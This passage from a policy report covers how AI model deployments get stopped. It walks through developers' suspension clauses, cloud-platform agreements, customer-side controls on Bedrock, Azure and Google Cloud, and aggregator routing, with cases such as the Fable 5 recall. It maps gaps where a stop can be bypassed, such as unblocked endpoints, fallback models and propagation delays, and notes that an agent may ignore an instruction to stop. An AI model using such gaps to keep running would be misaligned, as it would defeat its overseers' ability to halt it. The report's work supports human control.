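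How OpenAI's clause would apply to the nerve agent case depends on what counts as a Security Emergency. If the term covers only threats to OpenAI's own systems, the clause has the same gap as Anthropic's. An older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* would have closed that gap by letting OpenAI suspend a customer to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or any third party. The newer text looks narrower, though a broad definition of Security Emergency could cover the same cases.

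ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, captured a still more recent edition, dated January 1, 2026, and found it still in place in late October. The site's summary gives the third ground as "necessity to prevent harm", which might mean that OpenAI has gone back to broader wording. But a language model wrote the summary and no person checked it, so the phrase may just be a loose paraphrase of "Security Emergency".

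OpenAI could also withdraw a model without relying on its suspension clause, because the 2025 agreement allows it to update its services. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination but has no right to keep the model. Leaving may be expensive, because any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once when the agreement ends, unless the customer has terminated for cause. The agreement does not make clear whether losing a model would count as cause.

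The US government negotiated better terms. In a version that the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved on April 30, 2026, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend a government customer for breaking the agreement. It can suspend service only if the law requires it or to deal with a Security Emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI must keep providing the service during a dispute until the two sides resolve it. It must also refund unused fees if it discontinues a service that the customer has contracted for.

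Part of this probably follows from federal contracting rules, which an insurance company couldn't invoke. But OpenAI has accepted a contract that treats emergencies separately from ordinary breaches, and a large private customer whose claims department depends on the model could reasonably ask for the same.

Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI can end a customer's licence for software installed on the customer's own machines or in a private cloud by giving written notice. The customer must then permanently delete every copy. The licence covers using the software with OpenAI's services, so it probably applies to tools like Codex and not to model weights. OpenAI can't enforce the deletion remotely, but it could refuse the software's requests to any model that OpenAI serves itself.

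The table compares the clauses for customers who deal with the developer directly. The column for Anthropic also applies to Claude on Bedrock.

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, businesses, version v.050125 | OpenAI, US government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer breaks the rules | May suspend | May suspend | No right to suspend |
| Legal ground | Anthropic reasonably believes that serving the customer is illegal | The law requires suspension | The law requires suspension |
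| Danger | Risk to, or attack on, Anthropic's services | Security Emergency | Security Emergency |
| Other grounds | Higher costs, loss of a supplier, unpaid fees | Unpaid fees | None |
| Warning | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts, but may act without notice | Reasonable efforts, but may act without notice |
| Promise to keep the stop narrow | None | Reasonable efforts, in a Security Emergency | Reasonable efforts, in a Security Emergency |
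| Liability for a suspension | None | General limit, usually 12 months' fees | General limit, usually 12 months' fees |

### The agreements between developers and platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not parties to any of these licences. If a developer wants a customer suspended or a model withdrawn, its partnership agreement with the platform determines whether the platform has to comply, and how fast. The companies keep most of those agreements confidential.

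Competition authorities have seen more of these contracts than anyone else outside the companies. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on whether the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic might harm competition. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers or a cut of their revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control, or some exclusivity. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. These findings help explain why a developer might hesitate to annoy its cloud partner, but they don't establish which company could make the other take down a model.

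The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether each partnership was a merger it could investigate. In September 2024, it decided that Anthropic's UK turnover and its combined market share with Amazon were too small for their partnership to qualify. That November, it concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

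Material influence is a say in how another company runs its business. A platform with material influence over a developer might persuade it to delay or withdraw a model everywhere. But the platform doesn't need that influence to stop offering the model on its own cloud, or to delay removing it.

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it is responsible for delivering what it sells through the clouds. This is indirect evidence that its contracts give it a way to get its product off a platform, since it would be odd to claim that responsibility without one. The June withdrawal also suggests this, though Amazon may have acted out of goodwill or fear of the Commerce Department rather than obligation.

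If a developer's contract has an emergency suspension clause, the clause is most likely to become public in a securities filing. US rules generally require a company that is going public to file its material contracts as exhibits to the prospectus, though it may black out commercially sensitive passages. The company might well leave an emergency deadline for removing a model visible, because it would be of little use to a competitor.

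### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has drawn the most attention, partly because the companies have announced its main terms each time they changed them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The companies extended the partnership in January 2023. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had the right until 2030 to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, in products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Azure.

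In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, and the two companies rewrote their terms. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032. They also covered models developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, which would have ended Microsoft's rights under earlier terms. According to the announcement, the rights to those later models were subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies revised the arrangement again in spring 2026, allowing OpenAI's models to be offered on Bedrock. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but it could still have kept a non-exclusive licence.

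A fixed-term licence may limit a developer's ability to recall a model. OpenAI could switch off a flawed model on its direct service in minutes, but Microsoft has working copies on Azure and a right to use them into the next decade, so it might be entitled to keep serving the model. Doing so after OpenAI had called the model dangerous would be reckless, and Microsoft would face the lawsuits if anything went wrong. The companies are more likely to disagree when the danger is debatable, as it was with Fable 5, and thousands of Azure customers depend on the model. The phrase about guardrails may allow OpenAI to interrupt the licence, or it may refer only to precautions that Microsoft must take.

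In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that customers had no reason to worry if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to keep serving the product and to continue developing the technology by itself.

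Nadella was reassuring customers about a collapse at OpenAI, not claiming that Microsoft could keep selling a model against OpenAI's safety objections. The contract may well treat the two situations differently, but technically the weights on Azure would keep working in either case.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review the most capable OpenAI models before either company released them. In June 2024, the New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but confirmed after publication that they had, on a small scale.

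This was a limited trial, and there is no sign that it harmed anyone. It shows that joint approval can be weak when one partner already holds the weights. Microsoft could start the test without any action by the board, so it could overlook the requirement for the board's consent, by accident or otherwise. Stopping a model already in use is a different task from approving a launch. It is unclear whether the board ever had the power to order a model off Azure, or whether any such power survived the new terms of 2025 and 2026.

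The next table sorts the emergency terms by how much is known about them. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from a related document or the companies' actions.

| Contract | What is public | What is inferred | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its direct customers | The whole suspension clause | | How Anthropic would justify withdrawing a flawed model without a legal order |
| Anthropic and Bedrock customers | The same clause, as of August 2025 | Anthropic has to ask Amazon to carry it out | |
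| Anthropic and customers of Google's service | Anthropic was the contracting party in 2024 | A suspension clause like the one for Bedrock | Its current wording |
| Anthropic and Foundry customers | Anthropic sells and runs the model | Much the same clause, which Anthropic can carry out itself | |
| OpenAI and its direct customers | The clauses of 2025 and of the US government version | A similar clause in the 2026 edition | How far the emergency ground in the 2026 edition reaches |
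| OpenAI and Bedrock customers | Amazon sells OpenAI's models; GPT-6.1 Sol has safety exceptions to its retirement terms | Amazon carries out any suspension | Whether OpenAI can demand one |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon received a request in June 2026 and acted on it | Anthropic can demand a withdrawal | Deadlines, grounds for refusal, and what either owes the other |
| Google and Anthropic | Some of the financial terms | Anthropic can demand a withdrawal | Whether Google must comply, and how fast |
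| Microsoft and OpenAI | A licence until 2032, under the October 2025 terms | Microsoft could technically keep a model running | Whether OpenAI can interrupt the licence in an emergency |

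## How can a customer stop its own deployment?

The travel insurer can stop using Claude without asking Amazon or Anthropic and without giving a reason. Its administrators decide which people and programs in its AWS account may call a model, and can revoke that permission. Stopping everything at once is harder because there are several ways to reach a model, each with its own permission, and an agent does much of its work between calls to the model.

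### Open by default since October 2025

Until October 15, 2025, a Bedrock customer had to switch on each model on a page called Model Access before using it. Since then, customers in all of Amazon's commercial Regions have had automatic access to every "serverless" model, meaning one that needs no set-up by the customer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Amazon had announced the plan that August in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025). Amazon retired the Model Access page and told customers who had relied on it to write access policies instead, according to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. Blocks that customers had already written into such policies stayed in force.

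After the change, a user or program still needs permission to call a model, and has none by default. An administrator can grant it with a ready-made policy, AmazonBedrockFullAccess. Amazon widened this policy the same month to cover all serverless models, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A programmer who got the policy to test one small model can probably call the large ones too, including any that Amazon adds later.

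Anthropic still requires new customers to fill in a form about their intended use, but the form is a weak barrier. Amazon grants access as soon as the customer submits it, and Claude models on the Mantle endpoint don't require it, according to AWS's *Request access to models*.

AWS recommends that administrators block a model on Bedrock by denying calls to it. The first request to another company's model subscribes the customer to it, so canceling the subscription only works until the next request. Denying permission to subscribe doesn't block the first request either, since calls may succeed for up to 15 minutes while Bedrock sets up the subscription. Administrators also can't use that permission to single out models from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and several others, because Amazon doesn't sell them through AWS Marketplace.

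### Denying permission

A deny policy is a rule that blocks certain actions on the models it names. An administrator can attach it to one user or role. Amazon also offers a version, the service control policy, that covers a whole organisation or a group of its accounts. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, it overrides any permission that an administrator of a single account grants.

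AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample policy that the insurer can use to block one model or all of them. It denies ordinary requests, requests whose answers arrive piece by piece, and the creation of batch jobs, which process a large file of prompts in the background. The policy applies to new requests and jobs, so a batch job that is already running probably continues.

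If an insurer copied the sample, Fable 5 could probably still be reached through Mantle, because Mantle has its own permissions and the sample lists only those of Bedrock's older endpoint. Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* reports that an organisation-wide deny blocked a request on both endpoints, with error code 403 on Mantle and 401 on the older one. The Mantle error named a project (a container for a customer's work), not a model, as the resource the caller could not use. This suggests that a deny aimed at one model may not work in the same form on Mantle, and that the insurer might have to block Mantle altogether.

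A service control policy also has no effect on the organisation's management account, where it sets these policies. Small companies often start with a single account and add others later. If the insurer built its claims assistant in that first account, and it became the management account, an organisation-wide deny would not block the assistant.

Amazon now gives customers access to new models by default, so a list of forbidden models goes out of date with each launch. AWS suggests denying everything except a list of approved models. One of its sample policies denies all Bedrock actions on anything that isn't an approved model. Read literally, that would also block cancelling a batch job, because a job isn't a model. An administrator who applied the policy in an emergency could prevent the insurer's own accounts from cancelling their jobs, so it would be safer to cancel the jobs first or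 write a narrower policy.

A customer that wants to refuse some requests and keep serving the rest can use Bedrock Guardrails, which filters prompts and answers. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to enforce these filters across all of an organisation's accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Amazon claims that they help block up to 88% of harmful content. Even at that rate, about one harmful item in eight would get through, which may be acceptable for a chatbot but is not enough to stop a deployment.

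### How long a permission change takes

Cloud companies store permissions in many places, and a change takes time to reach all of them. During that time, a program may still be able to use a permission that its administrator has removed.

According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, as of August 3, 2026, a policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect, and possibly seven minutes or longer. Removing a user from a group that has access typically takes several minutes to take effect, and possibly hours. Group removals generally take longer than additions, which is a drawback in an emergency.

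According to Microsoft, an Azure administrator revokes access by removing a role assignment, the record that gives a user or program its role. The removal can take up to ten minutes to take effect, or several hours for a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for a program to use, according to the company's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* (role-based access control). Because an agent is a program, the longer delay may well apply to it.

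Amazon is less precise about how quickly a change takes effect. AWS says a change to a service control policy "immediately affects" everyone in the attached accounts. But *Troubleshoot IAM*, AWS's guide to its system for identities and permissions, warns that changes to users, roles and policies take time to spread, without giving a figure. Service control policies, which apply across an organisation, are probably subject to some delay too. AWS recommends checking that a change has taken effect before relying on it, which the insurer can do by sending a test request and seeing whether Bedrock refuses it.

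### Revoking keys and closing the network route

Some programs call Bedrock with an API key, a single secret string. According to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, an administrator can reset or delete a long-term key, or deactivate it and reactivate it later. Deactivating, resetting, or deleting a key stops only those using it, including a thief. If the claims assistant calls the model through a role instead of the key, it keeps running.

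Short-term keys last up to 12 hours, or until the session that created them ends, whichever comes first, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. They are harder to find. Creating one leaves no entry in Amazon's log, so an administrator sees it only once somebody uses it, as Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* points out. (Wiz is a cloud security company.)

The administrator can stop a short-term key by invalidating the session that created it, using a policy that denies every action to sessions that began before a chosen time. The policy applies across AWS, so an agent working in the same session would also lose access to the insurer's files and databases there, which helps if the goal is to halt the agent.

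An administrator can also use a policy to stop an identity from using Bedrock keys at all. Here too, the policy has to deny the action separately for each endpoint, because denying it only for the older one leaves the key working on Mantle.

The insurer's network staff could instead stop its servers from connecting to Bedrock, for instance with a firewall rule. This probably works within seconds and doesn't depend on Amazon's permission system. But it only covers the insurer's network, so a thief with a stolen key could keep using the model from elsewhere, and a batch job would keep running in Amazon's data centres. Blocking all outgoing traffic would also cut off the payout agent's connection to the bank and anything else on those servers that needs the internet.

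### Batch jobs and reserved capacity

The customer has to cancel a running batch job separately, by choosing "Stop job" in the AWS console or sending the equivalent command. The customer still pays for the tokens the model has already processed. AWS's *Stop a batch inference job* does not specify how long a job takes to stop.

Since December 2025, Bedrock has also offered asynchronous inference, in which a program starts a long request and collects the answer later. AWS says cancelling one of these requests requires a separate permission, so an agent's role may have permission to start them but not to cancel them.

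Reserved capacity, which Amazon calls Provisioned Throughput, guarantees a customer a certain volume of use. A customer that bought it by the "model unit" with a commitment can't delete it before the term ends, according to AWS's *Delete a Provisioned Throughput or cancel auto renew*. AWS's *GetProvisionedModelThroughput* lists terms of one month and six months. A customer that bought the newer kind, which Amazon sells by the token, can only cancel the automatic renewal.

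Ending reserved capacity therefore stops the charges eventually, but to stop using the model, the insurer has to deny the calls and keep paying for the unused capacity. It should also check that the deny policy covers the reserved capacity, which has a different identifier from the model in Amazon's system.

### Why the agent may carry on

If a customer cuts off the model, a tool that is already running continues, because it no longer needs the model. A payment still goes through, and a script that deletes old files runs to the end.

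Most businesses want a fallback model during an outage, but a fallback is dangerous when the agent itself is the problem. If the insurer has cut off the model because its agent is paying the wrong people, a fallback will give another model the same task and bank login. An allow-list on Bedrock can prevent a switch to another Bedrock model, but not to one the insurer buys from Google.

The insurer can stop the agent itself only if it has already built a way to do so into the program or the systems around it. The most useful mechanism is a stop signal, a setting stored outside the agent that the program checks before every model call and tool run. The check has to be in the program's code, because the model might not follow an instruction in the prompt to stop when asked.

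The agent also needs its own login for each tool. If it shares the finance department's login for the bank, the insurer can't cut off the agent without also locking out the finance department, and someone will hesitate to do that on payday.

It makes sense for the program to fall back to another model after a server error, but it should stop and alert a person if the error shows that somebody has denied permission, like the ones Classmethod recorded.

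Finally, the program should keep a list of running sessions and record each payment before and after sending it. Without that record, the insurer can't be sure which policyholders the agent has paid when it is stopped, and the agent could pay some of them twice when restarted.

All this assumes that the insurer runs the program. If Anthropic runs the session, as it does with Claude Managed Agents, the insurer also has to end it there.

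### An invented example

Suppose the insurer has 200 agent sessions running on Bedrock, each of which calls the model every 20 seconds, and a batch job of 50,000 prompts. All the numbers are invented except the documented delays. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The sessions are evenly spread, so they make 10 calls a second, or 600 a minute.
- The model takes 5 seconds to answer, and the tool run that follows takes 15. At any moment, 50 sessions are waiting for the model and 150 are running a tool.
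- After a permission change, answers already in progress still arrive, and the program acts on them.
- All sessions use the same role or key, and there is no fallback.
- The batch job started an hour ago and will take 24 hours at a steady pace, which is about 35 prompts a minute. The 24 hours come from Classmethod's *Optimizing Summarization of 14,000 Articles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference*, which gives that as the time within which jobs finish. A real job could be much faster.
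- Amazon checks permission when the insurer creates the job, and not again for each prompt.

The table counts what happens in the first minute after each action.

| Action | Model calls accepted | Tool runs finished | Batch prompts processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 35 |
| Organisation-wide deny, immediate effect | 0 | 200 | 35 |
| Deny policy on the agents' role, assumed two-minute delay | 600 | 600 | 35 |
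| Long-term key deactivated, assumed immediate effect | 0 | 200 | 35 |
| Network route to Bedrock closed, open connections cut | 0 | 150 | 35 |
| Batch job cancelled, assumed immediate effect | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Attempt to delete committed reserved capacity | 600 | 600 | 35 |
| Stop signal in the agents' program | 0 | 150 | 35 |

The two-minute delay is Google's typical figure, used here because Amazon gives none. The 200 tool runs in the second row are the 150 already under way plus 50 started by answers still in progress. With the stop signal, the program discards those 50 answers.

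If one tool run in ten sends a payment, an immediate deny still lets 20 payments out, and the stop signal lets out 15. If the deny is delayed by two minutes, 140 payments go out. That rises to 440 with a delay of seven minutes, the longer of Google's two figures, and to 620 with the ten minutes that Microsoft allows for. The delay matters far more than the choice between the faster methods, so the insurer would do best to use the stop signal first, then cancel the agent's bank login, and then change the permissions.

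A fallback would undo most of this. If each refused call went straight to a model the deny did not cover, the second row would match the first, with 600 calls and 600 tool runs.

Only cancelling the batch job stops it. Otherwise, it will run for almost 23 more hours to process the 47,882 prompts left after that first minute. Nobody has acted on the text it produces yet, so stopping it is probably less urgent than stopping the payments.

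### The limits of the customer's power

The insurer's actions affect only its own deployment. If it finds a dangerous flaw in the model, a rival using the same model will keep using it until someone warns the rival, or the platform or developer steps in.

The person who notices the problem may also lack the rights to act. Editing a service control policy requires signing in to the organisation's management account with specific permissions. On Azure, changing someone's role requires a role such as Role Based Access Control Administrator. An engineer who holds only a Bedrock API key can't use it to revoke the key. Many companies, for good reasons, give such rights to only a few people, who are probably asleep if an agent misbehaves at night.

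An unprepared change is risky even for someone with the rights to make it. AWS strongly recommends testing a service control policy thoroughly before applying it to the whole organisation, because a mistake can lock staff out of services they need. The insurer could write and test its emergency policy in advance, and give the engineer on night duty a role that can do little besides apply it. If it has not done this, an engineer who can shut down the servers running the agents should probably do so, though this would leave some half-finished claims to sort out in the morning.

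## Does a stop reach aggregators, resellers and products built on a model?

An engineer who denies access to Claude on Bedrock stops only the requests that go through the insurer's own Amazon account. The marketing team may still have Claude through an aggregator, and the programmers may still have it in a coding tool they subscribe to. Whether a stop by the developer or a platform would cut them off depends on how the aggregator or the coding tool's maker gets the model.

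### One key, many hosts

OpenRouter is an aggregator that gives each customer one address for requests and one API key. Customers can use these to reach more than 400 models on over 60 hosts, and the service handles about 100 trillion tokens a month, according to OpenRouter. A host may be the model's developer, a cloud platform, or a smaller company that runs models on its own or rented machines.

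If the marketing team asks OpenRouter for Claude, OpenRouter chooses which host serves it. By default, according to *Provider Routing* as of October 14, 2026, OpenRouter ranks last any host that had a significant outage in the previous 30 seconds. It then picks one of the cheapest of the others, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, and keeps the remaining hosts as fallbacks.

If three healthy hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The cheapest gets about 73% of requests, the next 18% and the dearest 8%. If the cheapest host drops the model, the other two split the traffic 69 to 31, and the marketing team may notice only a larger bill. (Requests that include tools, as an agent's usually do, follow a different ranking, based mainly on how well each host handles tool calls.)

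OpenRouter moves a request to another host automatically unless the customer turns this off. It moves a request to another model only if the customer has listed backups or let OpenRouter choose the model. A backup takes over when the first model is down or too busy, or when a moderation check flags the request, so a request that one developer's safeguards refuse may go straight to another developer's model. This is often harmless. For example, Vercel, which runs its own gateway, recommends backup models for ordinary coding requests that Fable 5's new classifiers stop, according to Zheng.

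Customers can also limit the routing. The insurer could list the hosts its whole account may use, or the hosts to avoid. If no permitted host offers the model, the request fails.

### Following a stop through the router

Anthropic, Azure, Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock all offered Fable 5 at launch, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. If Amazon alone had withdrawn the model, an aggregator connected to all four could have kept serving it through the other three.

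The switch might not be instant. OpenRouter lists server errors and rate limits as the triggers for trying the next host, and a withdrawn model may produce a different kind of error. In July, for example, Classmethod got an error from one of Bedrock's endpoints that Fable 5 did not exist. If an error like that does not trigger a switch, some requests would fail until OpenRouter removed Bedrock from its list of hosts for that model.

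A recall by the developer has to reach every host, and a slow host matters more when an aggregator routes requests to whichever hosts still serve the model. If Anthropic stopped its own service at six o'clock, Microsoft and Google followed by seven, and Amazon took until nine, the aggregator would send every request for the model to Amazon between seven and nine. The aggregator's customers would be among the last to lose the model, and Amazon would have more traffic to cut off than it had at six. The aggregator can avoid this delay by removing the model from its own service without waiting for the hosts.

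All this assumes a closed model, whose weights the developer has not published. Hosts of a closed model need the developer to run it or license it to them, but hosts of an open-weight model don't. DeepInfra, one of OpenRouter's hosts, offers DeepSeek-R1 and needs nothing more from DeepSeek to keep running it. Amazon plans to stop offering the same model on Bedrock in March 2027, but DeepInfra could still run its copy. Customers who switch hosts may get slightly worse answers, because some hosts run compressed copies of open-weight models to save money. OpenRouter lets customers filter by the degree of compression, but it has no quality score to filter by.

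The next table assumes that fallback between hosts is on and works.

| Stop | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer recalls the model | All requests, once every host has complied | Only requests to the developer's own service |
| Developer suspends the aggregator's account | Requests to the developer's direct service; those to other hosts may continue | Same, if the developer is one of the hosts |
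| One platform withdraws the model | None for long, if another host offers it | None for long, if another host offers it |
| Aggregator removes the model | All requests for it through that aggregator | All requests for it through that aggregator |
| Aggregator suspends one customer | All of that customer's requests through the aggregator | All of that customer's requests through the aggregator |

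An aggregator can stop an open-weight model more widely than the developer can, because removing the model ends the aggregator's customers' access through every host at once. Those customers can still go to a host directly.

An aggregator can also accidentally cut off access to every model it offers, so a company that uses one to avoid depending on a single host still depends on the aggregator. In August 2025, a database failure took all of OpenRouter down for about 50 minutes, including its fallbacks.

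Whether a single customer can be suspended also depends on whose account the request uses. By default, OpenRouter's customers share capacity that OpenRouter buys, so the host sees OpenRouter's account and may be unable to tell the insurer from anyone else. If Anthropic wanted to suspend only the insurer, it would have to ask OpenRouter. If a customer uses its own key instead, the host knows whose account it is serving and can suspend that customer directly. OpenRouter tries the customer's own key before its shared capacity, so a customer whose key stopped working could conceivably continue on the shared account. Some listings rule this out, including OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5 (batch)*, which is available only to customers with their own key.

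LiteLLM's customers can run its gateway software on their own servers. If they connect it to their own accounts with the hosts, there is no company in between that could stop them, on its own or at a developer's request.

### What the aggregators did in June 2026

Fable 5's withdrawal was a recall, so the aggregators had nowhere to send requests. Their notices show how they handled this.

Vercel suspended Claude Fable 5 on its gateway for all users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel said it was complying with the US directive and did not know whether the model would return. Its customers could still use other Claude models. Vercel restored Fable 5 on July 1.

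Netlify, which hosts websites and runs a similar gateway, warned customers on June 13 that requests to Fable 5 would fail until access returned, according to its *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify acknowledged the failures on its status page at 4:25 am Eastern, about seven hours after Amazon's notice, according to a copy in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). It marked the incident as resolved on June 15, although the model stayed offline for more than two more weeks. Netlify presumably did this because it had nothing left to fix, but a customer who read "resolved" and tried Fable 5 again would have got an error.

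LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* gives the best description of a clean stop. LLM Gateway closed both its Anthropic and Bedrock routes, returned an error saying that the model was no longer available, and made its router skip Fable 5 as a fallback. With both routes closed, a host that was slow to withdraw the model could not keep it available through the gateway. However, the notice is undated and attributes the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, not a government order. It may describe a separate dispute, in which case LLM Gateway closed the Bedrock route as well as Anthropic's own because of a disagreement with Anthropic.

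Automated checks by AI Pulse, a third party, still showed the model offline on OpenRouter on June 20, so OpenRouter evidently had no host still quietly serving it.

### Products with a model inside

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers subscribers models from several developers. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, but Copilot is a separate product from Foundry. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 on June 9 and reported in a note dated June 12 that it had suspended the model across all of Copilot following Anthropic's announcement. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 stayed available.

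GitHub does not say whether it bought Fable 5 from Anthropic or through a cloud platform, but programmers lost access in the recall either way. On business plans, Fable 5 was off by default, and an administrator had to enable it and accept Anthropic's 30-day data retention. A business whose administrator had never enabled it had no access to lose on June 12.

On July 1, GitHub (2026) announced on X that Claude Fable 5 was back. The model failed again on July 30, and GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributed the failure to an upstream provider. GitHub had to wait for that provider to restore the service.

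GitHub can also remove a model by itself, and it does so less abruptly when there is no emergency. On July 31, GitHub (2026) gave users until September 1 to stop using six models, four of them versions of Claude, and suggested a replacement for each. Subscribers on annual individual plans could keep Sonnet 4.6. The decision covered only Copilot, so businesses could still buy the same models from other sellers.

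On June 13, users of GitLab, a rival of GitHub, could still select Fable 5 in the chat assistant but got an error when they did, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). The errors continued until GitLab deployed a change that removed the model, and users then had to pick another one by hand.

After Fable 5 was switched off, a user who selected it in Cursor, an AI code editor, got answers from Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, while the menu still showed Fable. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead* confirmed the substitution and acknowledged that it looked confusing. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), from the newsletter The State of AI, reports that new requests elsewhere were sent to Opus 4.8 without notice. This did not happen everywhere, since GitLab's users got errors.

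If a product replaces a suspended model without telling users, they can keep working, but a programmer who trusts the displayed model name may review the code less carefully than she should. An error message interrupts her work but doesn't mislead her about which model she is using. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to record when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one, which they can't do if the vendor never tells them. It also recommends asking vendors whether they could keep routing requests to a suspended model until the customer acts.

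### Anthropic and Windsurf

Users of Windsurf, another AI code editor, relied heavily on Claude in 2025. On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. On June 5, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

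In this report's terms, Anthropic suspended one customer, Windsurf. To Windsurf's users it looked more like a withdrawal, since a model they had chosen became scarce because of who might own the editor. But Claude was still on sale everywhere else. Windsurf bought some capacity from other hosts, and users could connect their own Anthropic keys.

OpenAI's purchase fell through. Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf that July and announced that the editor had full access to Claude again. Windsurf has since become Devin Desktop, according to Vibe Coding Weekly.

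### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models, with a proposed shutoff on November 12.

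OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI relied on a clause that gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands, so it might have lost the right to leave if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. It did not accuse Cursor of misuse.

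OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. It would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said on X that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, a figure that many people there found hard to believe.

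IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reported that developers would still be able to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had outlined several ways to keep access. Developers using their own keys would have had accounts with OpenAI and paid it directly, and OpenAI could have suspended any one of them without affecting the others. Whether SpaceX could have bought the same models through Amazon or Microsoft would have depended on those platforms' terms and on what OpenAI could demand of them.

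The shutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor changed its name to Grok Build on November 30. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers, but the companies have not published those protections or the price.

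Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about the reasons for the change of mind, including that OpenAI wanted revenue before a stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to it. The threat ended in a contract with tighter terms, so announcing the stop well in advance may have helped OpenAI get terms that an immediate cut would not have.

| | Copilot and Fable 5, 2026 | Windsurf and Claude 3 models, 2025 | Cursor and OpenAI's models, 2026 |
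|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Same day | Less than five days | 76 days |
| Reason | US directive to Anthropic | Reported sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Purchase by SpaceX, which OpenAI did not trust |
| Remaining routes to the model | None for the general public | Other hosts; users' own keys | Users' own keys |
| Outcome | Back on July 1 | Full access after Cognition's purchase | New agreement on December 2; no cut |

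Anthropic and OpenAI objected to the owner or likely owner of a product, so other people could still use the models, and even that product's users had a workaround. In the Fable 5 case, the objection was to the model itself, so a programmer who switched from Copilot to another tool would not have found Fable 5 there either.

### Who may resell a model

The insurer's claims assistant is a product built on a model, which is not the kind of resale that worries developers. Anthropic's commercial terms allow customers to build Claude into products for their own customers. The 2025 edition forbade reselling the service itself without Anthropic's express approval, and the same clause forbade using it to build a competitor. OpenAI's business terms of the same period barred customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys.

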